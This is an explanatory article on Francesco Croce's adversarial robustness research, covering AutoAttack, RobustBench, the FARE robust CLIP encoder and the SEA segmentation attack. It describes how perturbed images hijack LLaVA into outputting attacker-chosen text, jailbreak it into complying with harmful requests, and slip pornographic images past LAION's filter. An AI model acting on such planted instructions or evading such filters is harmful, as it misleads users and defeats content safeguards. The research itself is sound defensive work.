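# Francesco Croce's Robustness Research at EPFL, 2023–2025

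## What is adversarial robustness, and what did Croce bring to EPFL?

Francesco Croce is an Italian computer scientist who works on adversarial robustness, which is a machine-learning model's ability to give the right answer even when someone has altered its input to make it fail. With his doctoral supervisor Matthias Hein, he wrote AutoAttack (2020), a set of four attacks for testing image classifiers. He also co-founded RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks classifiers by their AutoAttack scores. He was a postdoctoral researcher at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, from October 2023 until he left for Finland in October 2025. There he applied the same kind of testing to segmentation models, vision-language models and chatbots.

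Croce studied mathematics at the University of Turin, where he wrote a bachelor's thesis on tic-tac-toe on hypercubes and a master's thesis on generalised Poisson processes. He did his doctorate in Hein's group at the University of Tübingen from September 2017 to September 2023, and interned at DeepMind in London from June to November 2022. His doctoral thesis on the robustness of image classifiers won the German Association for Pattern Recognition's dissertation award for 2024. Since October 2025 he has been an assistant professor at Aalto University and a principal investigator at the ELLIS Institute Finland, a new centre for AI research.

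Croce's host at EPFL was the Theory of Machine Learning (TML) Laboratory, led by Nicolas Flammarion. EPFL's *Nicolas Flammarion* page places his work where machine learning, statistics and optimisation meet, so this was a theory group more than a security group. Croce already knew it well, having written two papers with Flammarion and Maksym Andriushchenko, who was Flammarion's doctoral student. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) described an attack that became part of AutoAttack, and *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) introduced the leaderboard. Croce mainly brought a way of testing robustness, which was valuable because such tests easily go wrong.

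### Perturbations and threat models

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen by optimisation to make a model fail. For example, a little noise can make a classifier mistake a dog for a bird. "Why this happens is a mystery," Croce said in an Aalto University profile, *research puzzle of when humans and AI don't see eye to eye*.

A claim that a model is robust means little without a threat model, which specifies what an attacker knows and may change. Most of Croce's work uses the ℓ∞ ("L-infinity") threat model, which limits how much each colour value in an image can change but not how many values can change. The limit is called the radius, ε.

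A digital image stores each pixel as three numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue. With ε = 4/255, the attacker may raise or lower each number by at most 4. A pixel with the values 120, 64 and 2 can end up with any red from 116 to 124, any green from 60 to 68 and any blue from 0 to 6, since no value can fall below 0. A viewer would struggle to tell most of these colours apart. The attack is strong because it can change every number in the image at once, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 of them. RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 8/255 for CIFAR-10, a set of very small pictures in ten classes.

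A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can therefore compute gradients, which show how the model's error changes with each colour value. A black-box attacker can only submit images and see the model's outputs. A white-box attacker can also do anything a black-box attacker can, so white-box tests should give lower scores.

### Attack and defence as one problem

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD). It computes the gradient of the loss (the measure of the model's error) with respect to the image, moves every colour value a fixed step in the direction that raises the loss, clips back whatever has left the allowed radius, and repeats. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this attack inside the training of the model and wrote the two together as one min-max problem:

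min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the model's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation, L for the loss and E for the average over the data. The attacker solves the inner maximization by finding the perturbation that raises the loss most, and the trainer solves the outer minimization by choosing weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation. Adversarial training alternates between the two, running a few steps of PGD on each batch of images and then updating the weights on the perturbed versions. It takes a lot of computation because every update includes a small attack, and it usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images somewhat.

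Mądry and his co-authors also started PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture has held up fairly well for networks trained with their method, but not for many other defences.

### Why a weak attack makes a defence look strong

Robust accuracy is the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Computing it exactly is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, so researchers run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. This gives only an upper bound, because the attack may have missed a perturbation that causes an error. Weaker attacks give higher scores, and researchers proposing a defence often chose the attack themselves.

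Some defences also make the attack fail without removing the model's weakness, an effect called gradient masking. The model's gradients stop being useful, so PGD moves in unhelpful directions or not at all, and the robustness score is misleadingly high. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from ICLR 2018 and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Some had steps with no derivative, some added randomness, and some chained so many computations together that the gradient vanished or exploded. They designed attacks to get around each obstacle and broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. They also listed warning signs of gradient masking, the most telling of which is a black-box attack that does better than a white-box one.

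Masking can be unintentional. PGD usually maximises the cross-entropy loss, whose gradient shrinks towards zero as the model's confidence in the correct class approaches 100 percent. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a thousand doesn't change its decisions, but the confidence rounds to 1 and the gradient rounds to 0. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this on a published CIFAR-10 model in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. PGD was ineffective against the model until they divided its scores by a constant. In their main test, the same model kept 79.67 percent accuracy against a cross-entropy attack and 40.22 percent against all four of their attacks.

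### AutoAttack

That paper introduced AutoAttack, which was meant to run without the tester choosing any attack settings. Two of its four parts are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. The step starts at twice the radius. At fixed checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, the algorithm halves the step and resumes from the best point found. One version maximises cross-entropy. The other maximises a new loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). This is the gap between the correct class's score and the best wrong score, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, with the sign reversed. Because DLR is a ratio, multiplying every score by a thousand doesn't change it. AutoAttack also runs a variant of this loss against nine wrong classes in turn.

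The new loss strengthened the attack more than the new step size did. Averaged over 43 models, robust accuracy was 54.84 percent under the best fixed-step PGD with cross-entropy, 54.00 percent under APGD with cross-entropy, and 48.53 percent under APGD with the DLR loss.

The other two attacks work differently. FAB, an earlier attack by Croce and Hein, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class, rather than the most damaging perturbation within a fixed radius. Square Attack, from the joint paper with EPFL, is the black-box attack. It picks a square patch at random, pushes the colours inside it to the edge of the allowed range, and keeps the change if the correct class's lead shrinks. It never uses a gradient, so gradient masking cannot stop it. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks succeeds. The mixture is needed because on at least one model the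 cross-entropy attack did 89 points worse than the best of the others.

Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 48 of the 49 models without a random component, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper. For the other, its result was within 0.03 points of that from an evaluation that used far more computation. The drop exceeded 10 points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of one defence on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, fell from a reported 64.25 percent to zero.

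AutoAttack also changed the ranking of defences, so anyone choosing one from the published numbers in 2020 could have picked one of the worse ones. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the two highest scores in the original papers were 68.7 and 66.9 percent, but under AutoAttack those models scored 36.45 and 26.93. The plain adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell only from 47.04 to 44.04, which put it ahead of both.

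### RobustBench and AutoAttack's standing today

RobustBench made such re-testing routine. When its paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2021, the leaderboard held more than 120 evaluations, and a library offered over 80 of the models for download. The organisers run AutoAttack themselves and record any outside attack that does better. They exclude classifiers that have zero gradients, random components, or an optimisation loop at prediction time, because no standard test handles these reliably. Croce and colleagues acknowledged that these exclusions could bias the ranking.

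They also published a case in which AutoAttack overestimated a defence's robustness. The defence had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4 percent and scored 18.50 percent under AutoAttack. Square Attack did much better than the gradient-based parts, which is the warning sign from 2018. Restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered the defence's score to 7.40 percent. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever its black-box part lowers the score by more than 0.2 points. They added that a high place on the leaderboard does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use.

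RobustBench and AutoAttack are still the reference tools six years later. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used standardised benchmark of its kind, but objects that it lists no ordinary models, so readers cannot see how much clean accuracy the robust ones lost. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object that AutoAttack tests at a single radius although model rankings can change at another, does not show how far its result is from the worst case, and uses a fixed amount of computation. At their largest computational budget, their own ensembles matched or beat AutoAttack on 10 of 13 held-out models under ℓ∞, and on 12 of 13 under ℓ2, which limits the overall size of the perturbation.

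But the margins under ℓ∞ are small. On an index where 100 percent means matching the best result from any attack in their pool at every radius, AutoAttack scored between 98.3 and 99.7 on those 13 models. The complaint about the single radius seems more serious, because when Scionis and colleagues varied it, all ten of their ImageNet models moved at least two places in the ℓ∞ ranking.

### Which papers belong to the EPFL years

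Croce developed AutoAttack at Tübingen, and Square Attack and RobustBench were collaborations from his doctoral years. The papers published around his move to EPFL are harder to attribute to one institution, because research often appears long after it begins.

Croce, Singh and Hein (2023) introduced the SEA attacks on segmentation models in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*. They first posted the paper in June 2023, four months before Croce started at EPFL. The 2024 version lists him at EPFL and his co-authors at Tübingen, so the paper is best seen as a Tübingen project that he finished as a postdoc. Croce and Hein (2023) presented an attack on promptable segmentation models in *Segment (Almost) Nothing*. They posted it in November 2023, when Croce was already at EPFL, but both list only Tübingen as their affiliation, so the paper belongs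 with his doctoral work.

*Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh et al., 2024) introduced FARE, a method for making the image encoder in vision-language models more robust to adversarial attacks. The paper dates from Croce's time at EPFL, but he is the only one of its four authors there. The joint first authors, Christian Schlarmann and Naman Deep Singh, are both from Tübingen, so crediting FARE to EPFL without mentioning these affiliations would be misleading.

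His papers from these years divide fairly clearly by subject and co-author. On the main vision papers, he continued to work with Hein and Singh, without Flammarion. Flammarion co-wrote the language-model papers, on fine-tuning and jailbreaks, which came from the Lausanne lab or larger collaborations that included it. Exceptions include a 2024 paper on measuring similarity across images and text, which Croce wrote with Flammarion and researchers at New York University.

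Croce also lists two grants that he co-wrote at EPFL. Google gave $100,000 in 2024 for "Safe GenAI via Robust Content Moderation Models", and Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, gave $200,000 in 2025 for "Robust LLM-based Scoring of Agent Alignment". Schmidt Sciences' *Nicolas Flammarion* page describes the second project as building and testing "safety judges", models that rate whether an AI agent has behaved safely. A judge that an attacker can mislead would make agents look safer than they are, much as testing a model with a weak attack makes it look more robust than it is.

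## Can a vision-language model be protected by retraining only its image encoder?

Many vision-language models use the same vulnerable image encoder, which comes from a model called CLIP. FARE, which Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces that encoder with a robust copy and leaves the rest of the model unchanged.

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, consists of two neural networks. The image encoder φ turns an image into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder ψ turns a text into an embedding in the same space. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images so that the embeddings of an image and its caption are close together.

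This allows CLIP to sort images into classes for which it had no specific training, which is known as zero-shot classification. The user writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class whose text embedding has the highest cosine similarity with the image embedding:

cos(φ(x), ψ(t)) = ⟨φ(x), ψ(t)⟩ / (‖φ(x)‖ ‖ψ(t)‖)

The cosine depends on the angle between the two embeddings, not their lengths. The ViT-L/14 version of CLIP correctly classifies 73.1 percent of images on average across 13 datasets, but almost none under attack at a radius of 2/255.

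LLaVA and OpenFlamingo are open models that describe images and answer questions about them. Both use CLIP's ViT-L/14 image encoder but not its text encoder. Their developers froze the encoder's weights and trained other parts to pass its output to a language model.

Models that share an image encoder also share its weaknesses. Schlarmann and colleagues perturbed images to ruin LLaVA's captions, then gave the same images to OpenFlamingo, which has a different language model. OpenFlamingo's caption score fell from 79.7 on unaltered images to 8.3. An attacker can therefore prepare images on a public model and use them against another model with the same encoder.

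### TeCoA and its two faults

The first method for making CLIP's image encoder robust was TeCoA, which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues published in 2023. It is ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, with CLIP's cosine similarities as the class scores. For a perturbed image z with the correct class y, the loss is

L_TeCoA = −log [ exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_y))) / Σ_k exp(cos(φ(z), ψ(t_k))) ]

where t_k is the sentence for class k.

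Schlarmann and colleagues found two faults in TeCoA. First, its training loss sums only over ImageNet's class names, so training can distort the embeddings of images from other categories. On a dataset of car models, accuracy on unaltered images fell from 77.9 percent to 37.9 percent after TeCoA training at 4/255.

The second fault is that the loss does not depend on the length of the embedding. Training could make one image's embedding three times longer and another's three times shorter without changing any cosine. That is harmless for zero-shot classification, but LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use the embeddings without rescaling them, and their other parts are tuned to the lengths that the original encoder produced.

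### How FARE works

FARE avoids both faults by dropping the labels and the text encoder. Everything built on CLIP already works with the original embedding φ_orig(x) of a clean image. If the new encoder gives nearly the same embedding for every allowed perturbation of that image, the rest of the model should keep working. The loss is the largest squared distance that an attacker can produce:

L_FARE(φ, x) = max over ‖z − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖φ(z) − φ_orig(x)‖²

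The unaltered image is one of the allowed choices of z, so the loss also limits how far a clean image's embedding can move. A single term therefore covers both robustness and compatibility with the old encoder. The distance is between whole vectors, so it reflects changes in length as well as angle.

Schlarmann and colleagues proved that a small shift in the embedding also preserves zero-shot classification. For any image x and text t, with φ_FT as the fine-tuned encoder,

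|cos(φ_FT(x), ψ(t)) − cos(φ_orig(x), ψ(t))| ≤ min(2/‖φ_orig(x)‖, 2/‖φ_FT(x)‖) · ‖φ_FT(x) − φ_orig(x)‖

The proof relies on the text embedding affecting the cosine only through its direction. The cosine therefore cannot change by more than the distance between the two image embeddings after both are scaled to length 1. By the triangle inequality, that distance is at most twice the distance between them before scaling, divided by the original length of either one.

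Suppose the original image embedding has length 10 and fine-tuning moves it by 0.5. Its cosine similarity with any text embedding changes by at most 2/10 × 0.5 = 0.1. If the correct class's similarity was more than 0.2 above every other class's, the prediction stays the same.

Real shifts are much larger than in this example. For FARE trained at 4/255, the mean squared shift on clean ImageNet images was 47.6, or a distance of about 6.9. TeCoA's mean squared shift was 292.7, about six times as large. With an embedding of length 10, the theorem would allow a shift of 6.9 to cause a change of 1.4, which is almost no guarantee for a quantity that runs from −1 to 1. The theorem gives a reason to keep the shift small, but the evidence for FARE comes from experiments.

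### Results in LLaVA and OpenFlamingo

Schlarmann and colleagues fine-tuned the ViT-L/14 encoder for two passes through ImageNet, with 10 PGD steps per image. They estimated that this took about 0.2 percent of the compute used for CLIP's original training. They trained versions at perturbation radii of 2/255 and 4/255, trained TeCoA encoders in the same way, and put each encoder into LLaVA and OpenFlamingo without retraining anything else.

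The table gives average scores over two captioning and two question-answering datasets. The captioning score is CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The question-answering score is accuracy.

| Image encoder | LLaVA, clean | LLaVA, 4/255 | OpenFlamingo, clean | OpenFlamingo, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 76.2 | 1.0 | 53.0 | 0.4 |
| TeCoA, trained at 2/255 | 61.6 | 19.0 | 46.4 | 13.3 |
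| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 71.1 | 20.1 | 51.4 | 11.9 |
| TeCoA, trained at 4/255 | 55.2 | 24.0 | 41.9 | 13.7 |
| FARE, trained at 4/255 | 65.0 | 26.3 | 47.5 | 14.3 |

FARE's main advantage over TeCoA is on clean images. In LLaVA, at the larger training radius, FARE scores 9.8 points higher than TeCoA on clean images but only 2.3 points higher under attack. Its protection is also partial, since an attacker can still lower the FARE model's score by about 60 percent from its clean level.

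These scores are low partly because the attack was strong. It runs APGD against several reference captions or answers in turn, drops the images it has already broken, and spends its most compute-intensive steps on the rest. On a sample of 200 images, OpenFlamingo with FARE had a caption score of 55.6 under an earlier attack by Schlarmann and Hein at 4/255. The new attack lowered that to 21.7, less than half, and took about 40 minutes instead of five hours.

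### Are targeted attacks "no longer possible"?

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses the exact text the model will produce. Someone could post a picture online that makes an assistant tell its users to visit a fraudulent website. According to the paper's abstract, such hidden attacks on users are "no longer possible" once the robust encoder replaces the original.

The evidence is a test on LLaVA with six target texts and 25 images for each. One target was "Sell your stocks. Financial markets are crashing", and another was a command to send an email. With 10,000 APGD steps at a radius of 4/255, the attack succeeded on all 150 images with the original CLIP and on none with FARE trained at 4/255. TeCoA trained at the same radius also stopped every attack, but its captions were worse.

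This is a strong result, but "no longer possible" overstates it. With no successes in 150 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2 percent. The test also counted only exact copies of the target text and included no attacks beyond the radius used in training.

In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026) retrained FARE for a higher image resolution and ran targeted attacks with the same number of steps. FARE partly resisted the attacks at smaller radii, but at 8/255 they largely succeeded again. An 8/255 perturbation is easier to notice, and Schlarmann and colleagues say that an attentive user could notice one even at 4/255. The claim therefore holds fairly well for nearly invisible changes, but not for somewhat more visible ones.

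They made more cautious claims about jailbreaks, in which an image gets the model to comply with harmful requests. Of 40 harmful requests, LLaVA with the original CLIP complied with 12 when the image was unaltered and 24 when it was perturbed at 16/255. With FARE, it complied with 13 and 15. At 64/255, a very visible change, it complied with 36 using CLIP and 23 using FARE. They call this test preliminary and warn that it may overestimate robustness, because they used one existing attack and did not try to improve it.

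### What the robust encoder loses

This protection reduces accuracy even for users whom nobody attacks. With FARE trained at 4/255, average zero-shot accuracy on clean images falls from 73.1 to 61.1 percent. The worst case is EuroSAT, a set of satellite photographs sorted by land use, where accuracy falls from 62.6 to 18.3 percent. TeCoA does slightly better there, at 22.5 percent. Training the encoder to preserve its embeddings of ImageNet photographs evidently does not preserve its embeddings of very different images.

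LLaVA's accuracy on questions about text in images also falls, from 37.1 to 27.6 percent. Its score on POPE, which tests whether a model hallucinates objects in images, drops from 84.5 to 76.3. Training at 2/255 reduces these losses and may be the better choice for a system that is rarely attacked.

### Robust encoders and human judgements of similarity

Robust training improves results on clean images for at least one task, measuring how similar two images look. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues, 2025) uses the distance between the images' embeddings as the measure. Croce did this work at EPFL with the three Tübingen researchers who co-wrote the FARE paper.

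The main test used NIGHTS, a dataset in which people saw a reference image and chose which of two others resembled it more. With ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional version of CLIP's image encoder, the embeddings agreed with the human choice 87.2 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 90.6 percent with FARE training and to 92.3 percent with TeCoA training. Under attack at 4/255, the original encoder scored zero and the FARE version scored 74.3 percent. Square Attack, the black-box method from AutoAttack, did not lower the robust scores further, so gradient masking is unlikely to explain them.

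Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training suppresses features that a tiny perturbation can change, leaving those that carry more of an image's meaning. This fits Croce's remark to Aalto University that features "very important for humans are not important for models and vice versa". He called the odd ways models solve tasks a safety and legal concern.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. The researchers started from a noisy grey image and adjusted it until its embedding matched that of a photograph. With ordinary CLIP, the result looked like noise. With the robust encoders, it became a recognisable version of the photograph, sometimes including small details such as text.

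Evidence that robustness makes a model more like a human is still limited. FARE's advantage over ordinary CLIP on clean NIGHTS images disappears after both encoders are trained further on that dataset, with CLIP scoring 95.4 percent and FARE 95.3. Croce and colleagues also say they do not yet know why robust encoders do so well on these tests.

### Detecting unsafe images

The same distance can filter pornography out of a dataset. Croce and colleagues collected 1,500 labelled images (500 safe, 500 pornographic and 500 in between) and gave each new image the label of its nearest neighbour. The attacker knew the encoder but not the labelled collection, and could change each colour value by up to 8/255. This setting is realistic because many filters use public encoders.

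Ordinary CLIP detected 91.6 percent of unaltered pornographic images, and FARE detected 92.2 percent. When an attacker tried to make these images look safe, CLIP's detection rate fell to 4.2 percent and FARE's to 75.0 percent. When the attacker tried to make safe images look unsafe, FARE recognised only 50.6 percent of them as safe, down from 88.6 percent without an attack. The filter is therefore much better at preventing an attacker from getting pornographic images through than from getting harmless ones removed.

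They also attacked the detector that the organisation LAION used to clean its public collection of billions of images. Its detection rate fell from 99.6 to 28.2 percent, and to zero when the attacker knew the whole detector. When they rejected every image that either LAION's detector or the FARE filter flagged, the detection rate under attack rose to 91.0 percent, but the share of unaltered safe images accepted fell from 98.2 to 89.6 percent.

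Two of Croce's 2024 papers address related problems. UniSim, with Flammarion, extends similarity measurement from pairs of images to images and text. *Perturb and Recover*, with Singh and Hein, uses fine-tuning to remove backdoors from CLIP. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data, so it needs a different defence from FARE.

### Better encoders and stronger tests

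Later researchers have mostly accepted that the image encoder is the right place to start, but have criticised how FARE trains it. In *Quality Text, Robust Vision*, Waseda, Sugawara and Echizen (2025) object that FARE perturbs each training image only to move it away from its own original embedding, whereas real attacks on CLIP often use text as a guide. Their method, QT-AFT, also pushes the image away from a detailed caption. It raised average clean accuracy on 16 datasets only from 50.3 to 51.6 percent, but they report that it was the most robust of the methods they compared on 12 of the 16. It did not recover the accuracy lost on EuroSAT, where it scored 19.2 percent against FARE's 21.9.

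A more serious criticism is that two passes through ImageNet are too little training. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) trained LLaVA to work with encoders that had already undergone adversarial training on web-scale images and text. On COCO, a standard captioning dataset, their largest encoder scored 76.6 under attack at 4/255, against 35.1 for FARE. Without an attack it scored lower than FARE, at 110.4 against 117.3, and it was clearly worse at questions about text in images. The rest of the model also needs retraining, which removes FARE's main convenience.

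FARE's measured robustness depends very much on the attack used to test it. In a 2026 study, Malik and colleagues report results for two attacks at the same radius, 8/255. FARE's average caption score was 39.0 under the ordinary attack and 13.0 under the stronger one.

The ordinary attack runs 100 APGD steps against one reference caption. The resulting caption can differ from that reference but still resemble the others, which also count towards the score. The starred attack tries several references, then attacks the surviving images again with more precise arithmetic. It follows a procedure that FARE's creators had developed, so the lower score is the fairer measure of FARE at this radius.

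AdvXLCLIP-L, the best encoder of the same size in that study, scored 64.1 under the ordinary attack and 41.6 under the stronger one. These scores were 1.6 and 3.2 times FARE's, so much of the relative difference appeared only under the stronger attack.

Malik and colleagues also tried adversarial training on LLaVA's other parts. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, this lowered the clean caption score from 100.3 to 54.8 and left the score under the starred attack close to zero. With AdvXLCLIP-L, it raised the caption score under that attack from 41.6 to 43.5 and accuracy on questions from 25.9 to 30.2 percent. Most of the protection against perturbed images thus came from the encoder.

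However, a robust image encoder does not protect CLIP's text encoder. Abad Rocamora, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Robustness in Both Domains* by using CLIP to sort news articles by topic. With FARE's image encoder and the original text encoder, accuracy fell from 78.7 to 44.5 percent when an attacker could change a single character. The work came from Tübingen and a different EPFL laboratory, and Croce was not involved.

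Their method, LEAF, applies FARE's idea to text by keeping the embedding of an altered sentence close to that of the original. It raised accuracy under attack to 63.2 percent, while robust accuracy on ImageNet images fell only from 47.6 to 46.0 percent. LEAF helps systems that use CLIP's text encoder, such as image search and image generators, but not LLaVA, where the user's words go directly to the language model. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained the two encoders separately and did not test attacks that change the image and the text together.

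## How robust are segmentation models under stronger attacks?

Semantic segmentation assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. Self-driving cars and medical software use it to locate things precisely. Few researchers had tested segmentation models with strong attacks when Croce, Singh and Hein took up the subject in 2023. Their paper introduced the Segmentation Ensemble Attack (SEA), a counterpart to AutoAttack, and PIR-AT, a way to train robust segmentation models with less computation.

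Researchers mostly report two scores. Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels the model classifies correctly. Intersection over union (IoU), calculated for each class, is the number of pixels the model correctly assigns to the class divided by the number that belong to the class, that the model assigns to it, or both. If a cat covers 1,000 pixels and the model labels 900 of them as cat, plus 300 pixels of sofa, the IoU for cat is 900/1,300, or 69 percent. The mean over all classes is the mIoU. Researchers usually pool each class's pixels across the whole test set before dividing, a choice later disputed.

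### Why cross-entropy fails as an attack objective

To fool a segmentation model, a single perturbation has to change 100,000 decisions or more, compared with one for an image classifier. The obvious attack, running PGD on the summed cross-entropy loss of all the pixels, works badly.

In a model with two classes, the gradient of cross-entropy with respect to each class score has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to a pixel's true class. The size is 0.99 for a pixel that is already wrong with p = 0.01, and 0.1 for one that is still right with p = 0.9. The wrong pixel therefore has about ten times as much influence on the attack's next step, although making it more wrong gains the attacker nothing. This does no harm in image classification, because the model makes only one decision per image and the attack is over once that decision changes.

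Two earlier attacks were designed to correct the imbalance. SegPGD, from 2022, gives misclassified pixels no weight at first, then raises it until they count almost as much as the others. CosPGD, from 2023, weights each pixel by how closely the prediction matches the true label, so confident errors count for less.

### The three losses in SEA

Croce and colleagues replaced cross-entropy with three other losses. The first is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the predicted probabilities **p** and the distribution **e** that puts all its weight on the true class:

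L_JS = ½ KL(**p** ‖ **m**) + ½ KL(**e** ‖ **m**), with **m** = (**p** + **e**)/2

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Unlike cross-entropy, this loss has an upper limit, and its gradient shrinks to zero as p approaches zero. In the two-class example, the gradient is 0.023 for the misclassified pixel and 0.034 for the correctly classified one, so the correctly classified pixel now has more influence. A pixel at p = 0.5, on the boundary between the classes, has a gradient of 0.137, so the attack concentrates on pixels near the boundary without any extra rule.

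The second loss, masked cross-entropy, ignores every pixel that is already misclassified. Nothing then keeps those pixels misclassified, so a later step can undo the errors and the attack may oscillate.

The third loss targets mIoU. An attacker cannot optimise mIoU one image at a time, because it depends on all the test images together. Croce and colleagues therefore used an upper bound. For a class s, let TP be the pixels correctly given to s, FP those wrongly given to it, and FN those of s that the model missed. Then

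IoU_s = TP / (TP + FP + FN) ≤ TP / (TP + FN) = accuracy on class s

Averaging over the classes shows that mIoU never exceeds class-balanced accuracy, in which every class counts equally however few pixels it has. Class-balanced accuracy is a sum over pixels, each weighted by one over the size of its class, so an attacker can lower it image by image. The third loss is masked cross-entropy with these weights. Croce and colleagues took the class sizes from the training images to avoid using information from the test set.

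Which loss works best depends on the attack radius. On a robust model for PASCAL-VOC, a dataset of photographs with 20 kinds of object, the Jensen-Shannon attack was slightly stronger at 4/255, lowering accuracy to 88.7 percent, compared with 89.2 percent for the masked attack. At 12/255 the masked attack was clearly stronger, lowering accuracy to 31.5 percent, compared with 38.6 percent for Jensen-Shannon. Croce and colleagues conjecture that at large radii, misclassified pixels are so far from the decision boundary that they rarely become correct again, so the attack can safely ignore them.

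### The shrinking radius and the worst case

SEA runs APGD for 300 steps with each loss. In early experiments the attack sometimes got stuck, even though a larger radius would eventually bring accuracy down to zero. Croce and colleagues therefore start with a larger radius than the threat model allows, using 2ε for the first 90 steps, 1.5ε for the next 90, and ε for the last 120. Each time the radius shrinks, they clip the perturbation to the new range and continue from there. With the same number of steps, this schedule beat both a single long run and three random restarts in almost every case.

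The last stage combines the three attacks. For pixel accuracy, the tester keeps the attack that lowers accuracy most on each image. This may not give the lowest mIoU, because the best choice for one image depends on the choices for all the others. With three attacks and the 1,449 validation images of PASCAL-VOC, there are 3^1449 combinations. SEA starts from the attack with the lowest overall mIoU, goes through the images in random order, and switches an image to another attack whenever that lowers the overall mIoU. It usually stops improving after five to ten rounds. The result may not be the true minimum, so the reported mIoU could still be slightly too high.

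### What SEA found

The table gives pixel accuracy on PASCAL-VOC. Each attack ran for 300 steps, except SEA, which ran for 300 steps in each of its three parts. DDC-AT is a 2021 defence that trains on a mixture of clean and perturbed images. PIR-AT is Croce and colleagues' method.

| Model and radius | CosPGD | SegPGD | SEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDC-AT, 2/255 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 0.2 |
| PIR-AT, 4/255 | 89.0 | 88.7 | 88.6 |
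| PIR-AT, 8/255 | 77.8 | 74.2 | 71.7 |
| PIR-AT, 12/255 | 56.6 | 45.3 | 28.1 |

DDC-AT offers practically no protection even at 2/255, a quarter of the usual radius. For the PIR-AT model, the choice of attack hardly matters at the training radius of 4/255 but changes the result by up to 28.5 points at 12/255. SEA's advantage is therefore greatest where a model is starting to fail. Running 500 steps instead of 300 lowered the scores by only about 0.1 points.

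Croce and colleagues acknowledge that SEA has no counterpart to AutoAttack's Square Attack and could therefore overestimate the robustness of a defence that masks its gradients. They considered developing an efficient black-box attack on segmentation a separate research problem. They argue that adversarial training rarely causes masking, and they tested one of their ADE20K models with perturbations made on other models. At 4/255, these perturbations lowered its accuracy from 69.1 to 66.3 percent at worst, while SEA lowered it to 55.3 percent. SEA is expected to lower accuracy more than transferred perturbations when gradients are informative, but this test is a much weaker check than a dedicated black-box attack.

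### PIR-AT: starting from a robust classifier

A segmentation model usually has a backbone, which extracts features from the image, and a decoder, which turns them into a map of classes. Developers normally start the backbone from an ordinary ImageNet classifier. PIR-AT (Pre-trained ImageNet Robust Adversarial Training) changes only this starting point. It uses a classifier that has already had adversarial training, and then continues with adversarial training on the segmentation task.

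The saving matters because each attack step adds roughly as much computation as one more training run. The next table shows the accuracy on PASCAL-VOC, under SEA at 4/255, of models that Croce and colleagues trained with two attack steps per image.

| Starting point | Epochs | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 50 | 93.4 | 2.6 |
| Robust classifier (PIR-AT) | 50 | 92.9 | 86.7 |
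| Ordinary classifier | 300 | 93.1 | 86.5 |

Training from an ordinary starting point thus takes six times as many epochs (passes through the data) to reach the same robustness. With five attack steps the gap at 50 epochs is much smaller, 88.6 against 86.7 percent, so the robust start helps most when training uses little compute. The sixfold saving also excludes the compute needed to train the robust classifier. Croce and colleagues do not count this because public weights exist, and the weights for their main models came from an earlier paper by the same three researchers.

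Croce and his co-authors trained their models with plain cross-entropy, the loss they had rejected for attacks. As they had expected, training with SEA's losses brought no improvement. Those losses give little or no weight to confident errors, which helps an attack, but training has to correct those errors.

ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with 150 classes, is harder. PIR-AT kept 55.5 percent accuracy and 17.2 percent mIoU on it at 4/255, compared with 52.2 and 12.8 percent for the same training from an ordinary initialization. Croce and colleagues believe these were the first robust models for the dataset. Robust training also reduces clean performance more on ADE20K, where clean mIoU is 31.7 percent, compared with 41.1 percent for an ordinary model of the same design. On PASCAL-VOC, it lowers clean accuracy by less than a point.

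### Do robust models lose the small objects?

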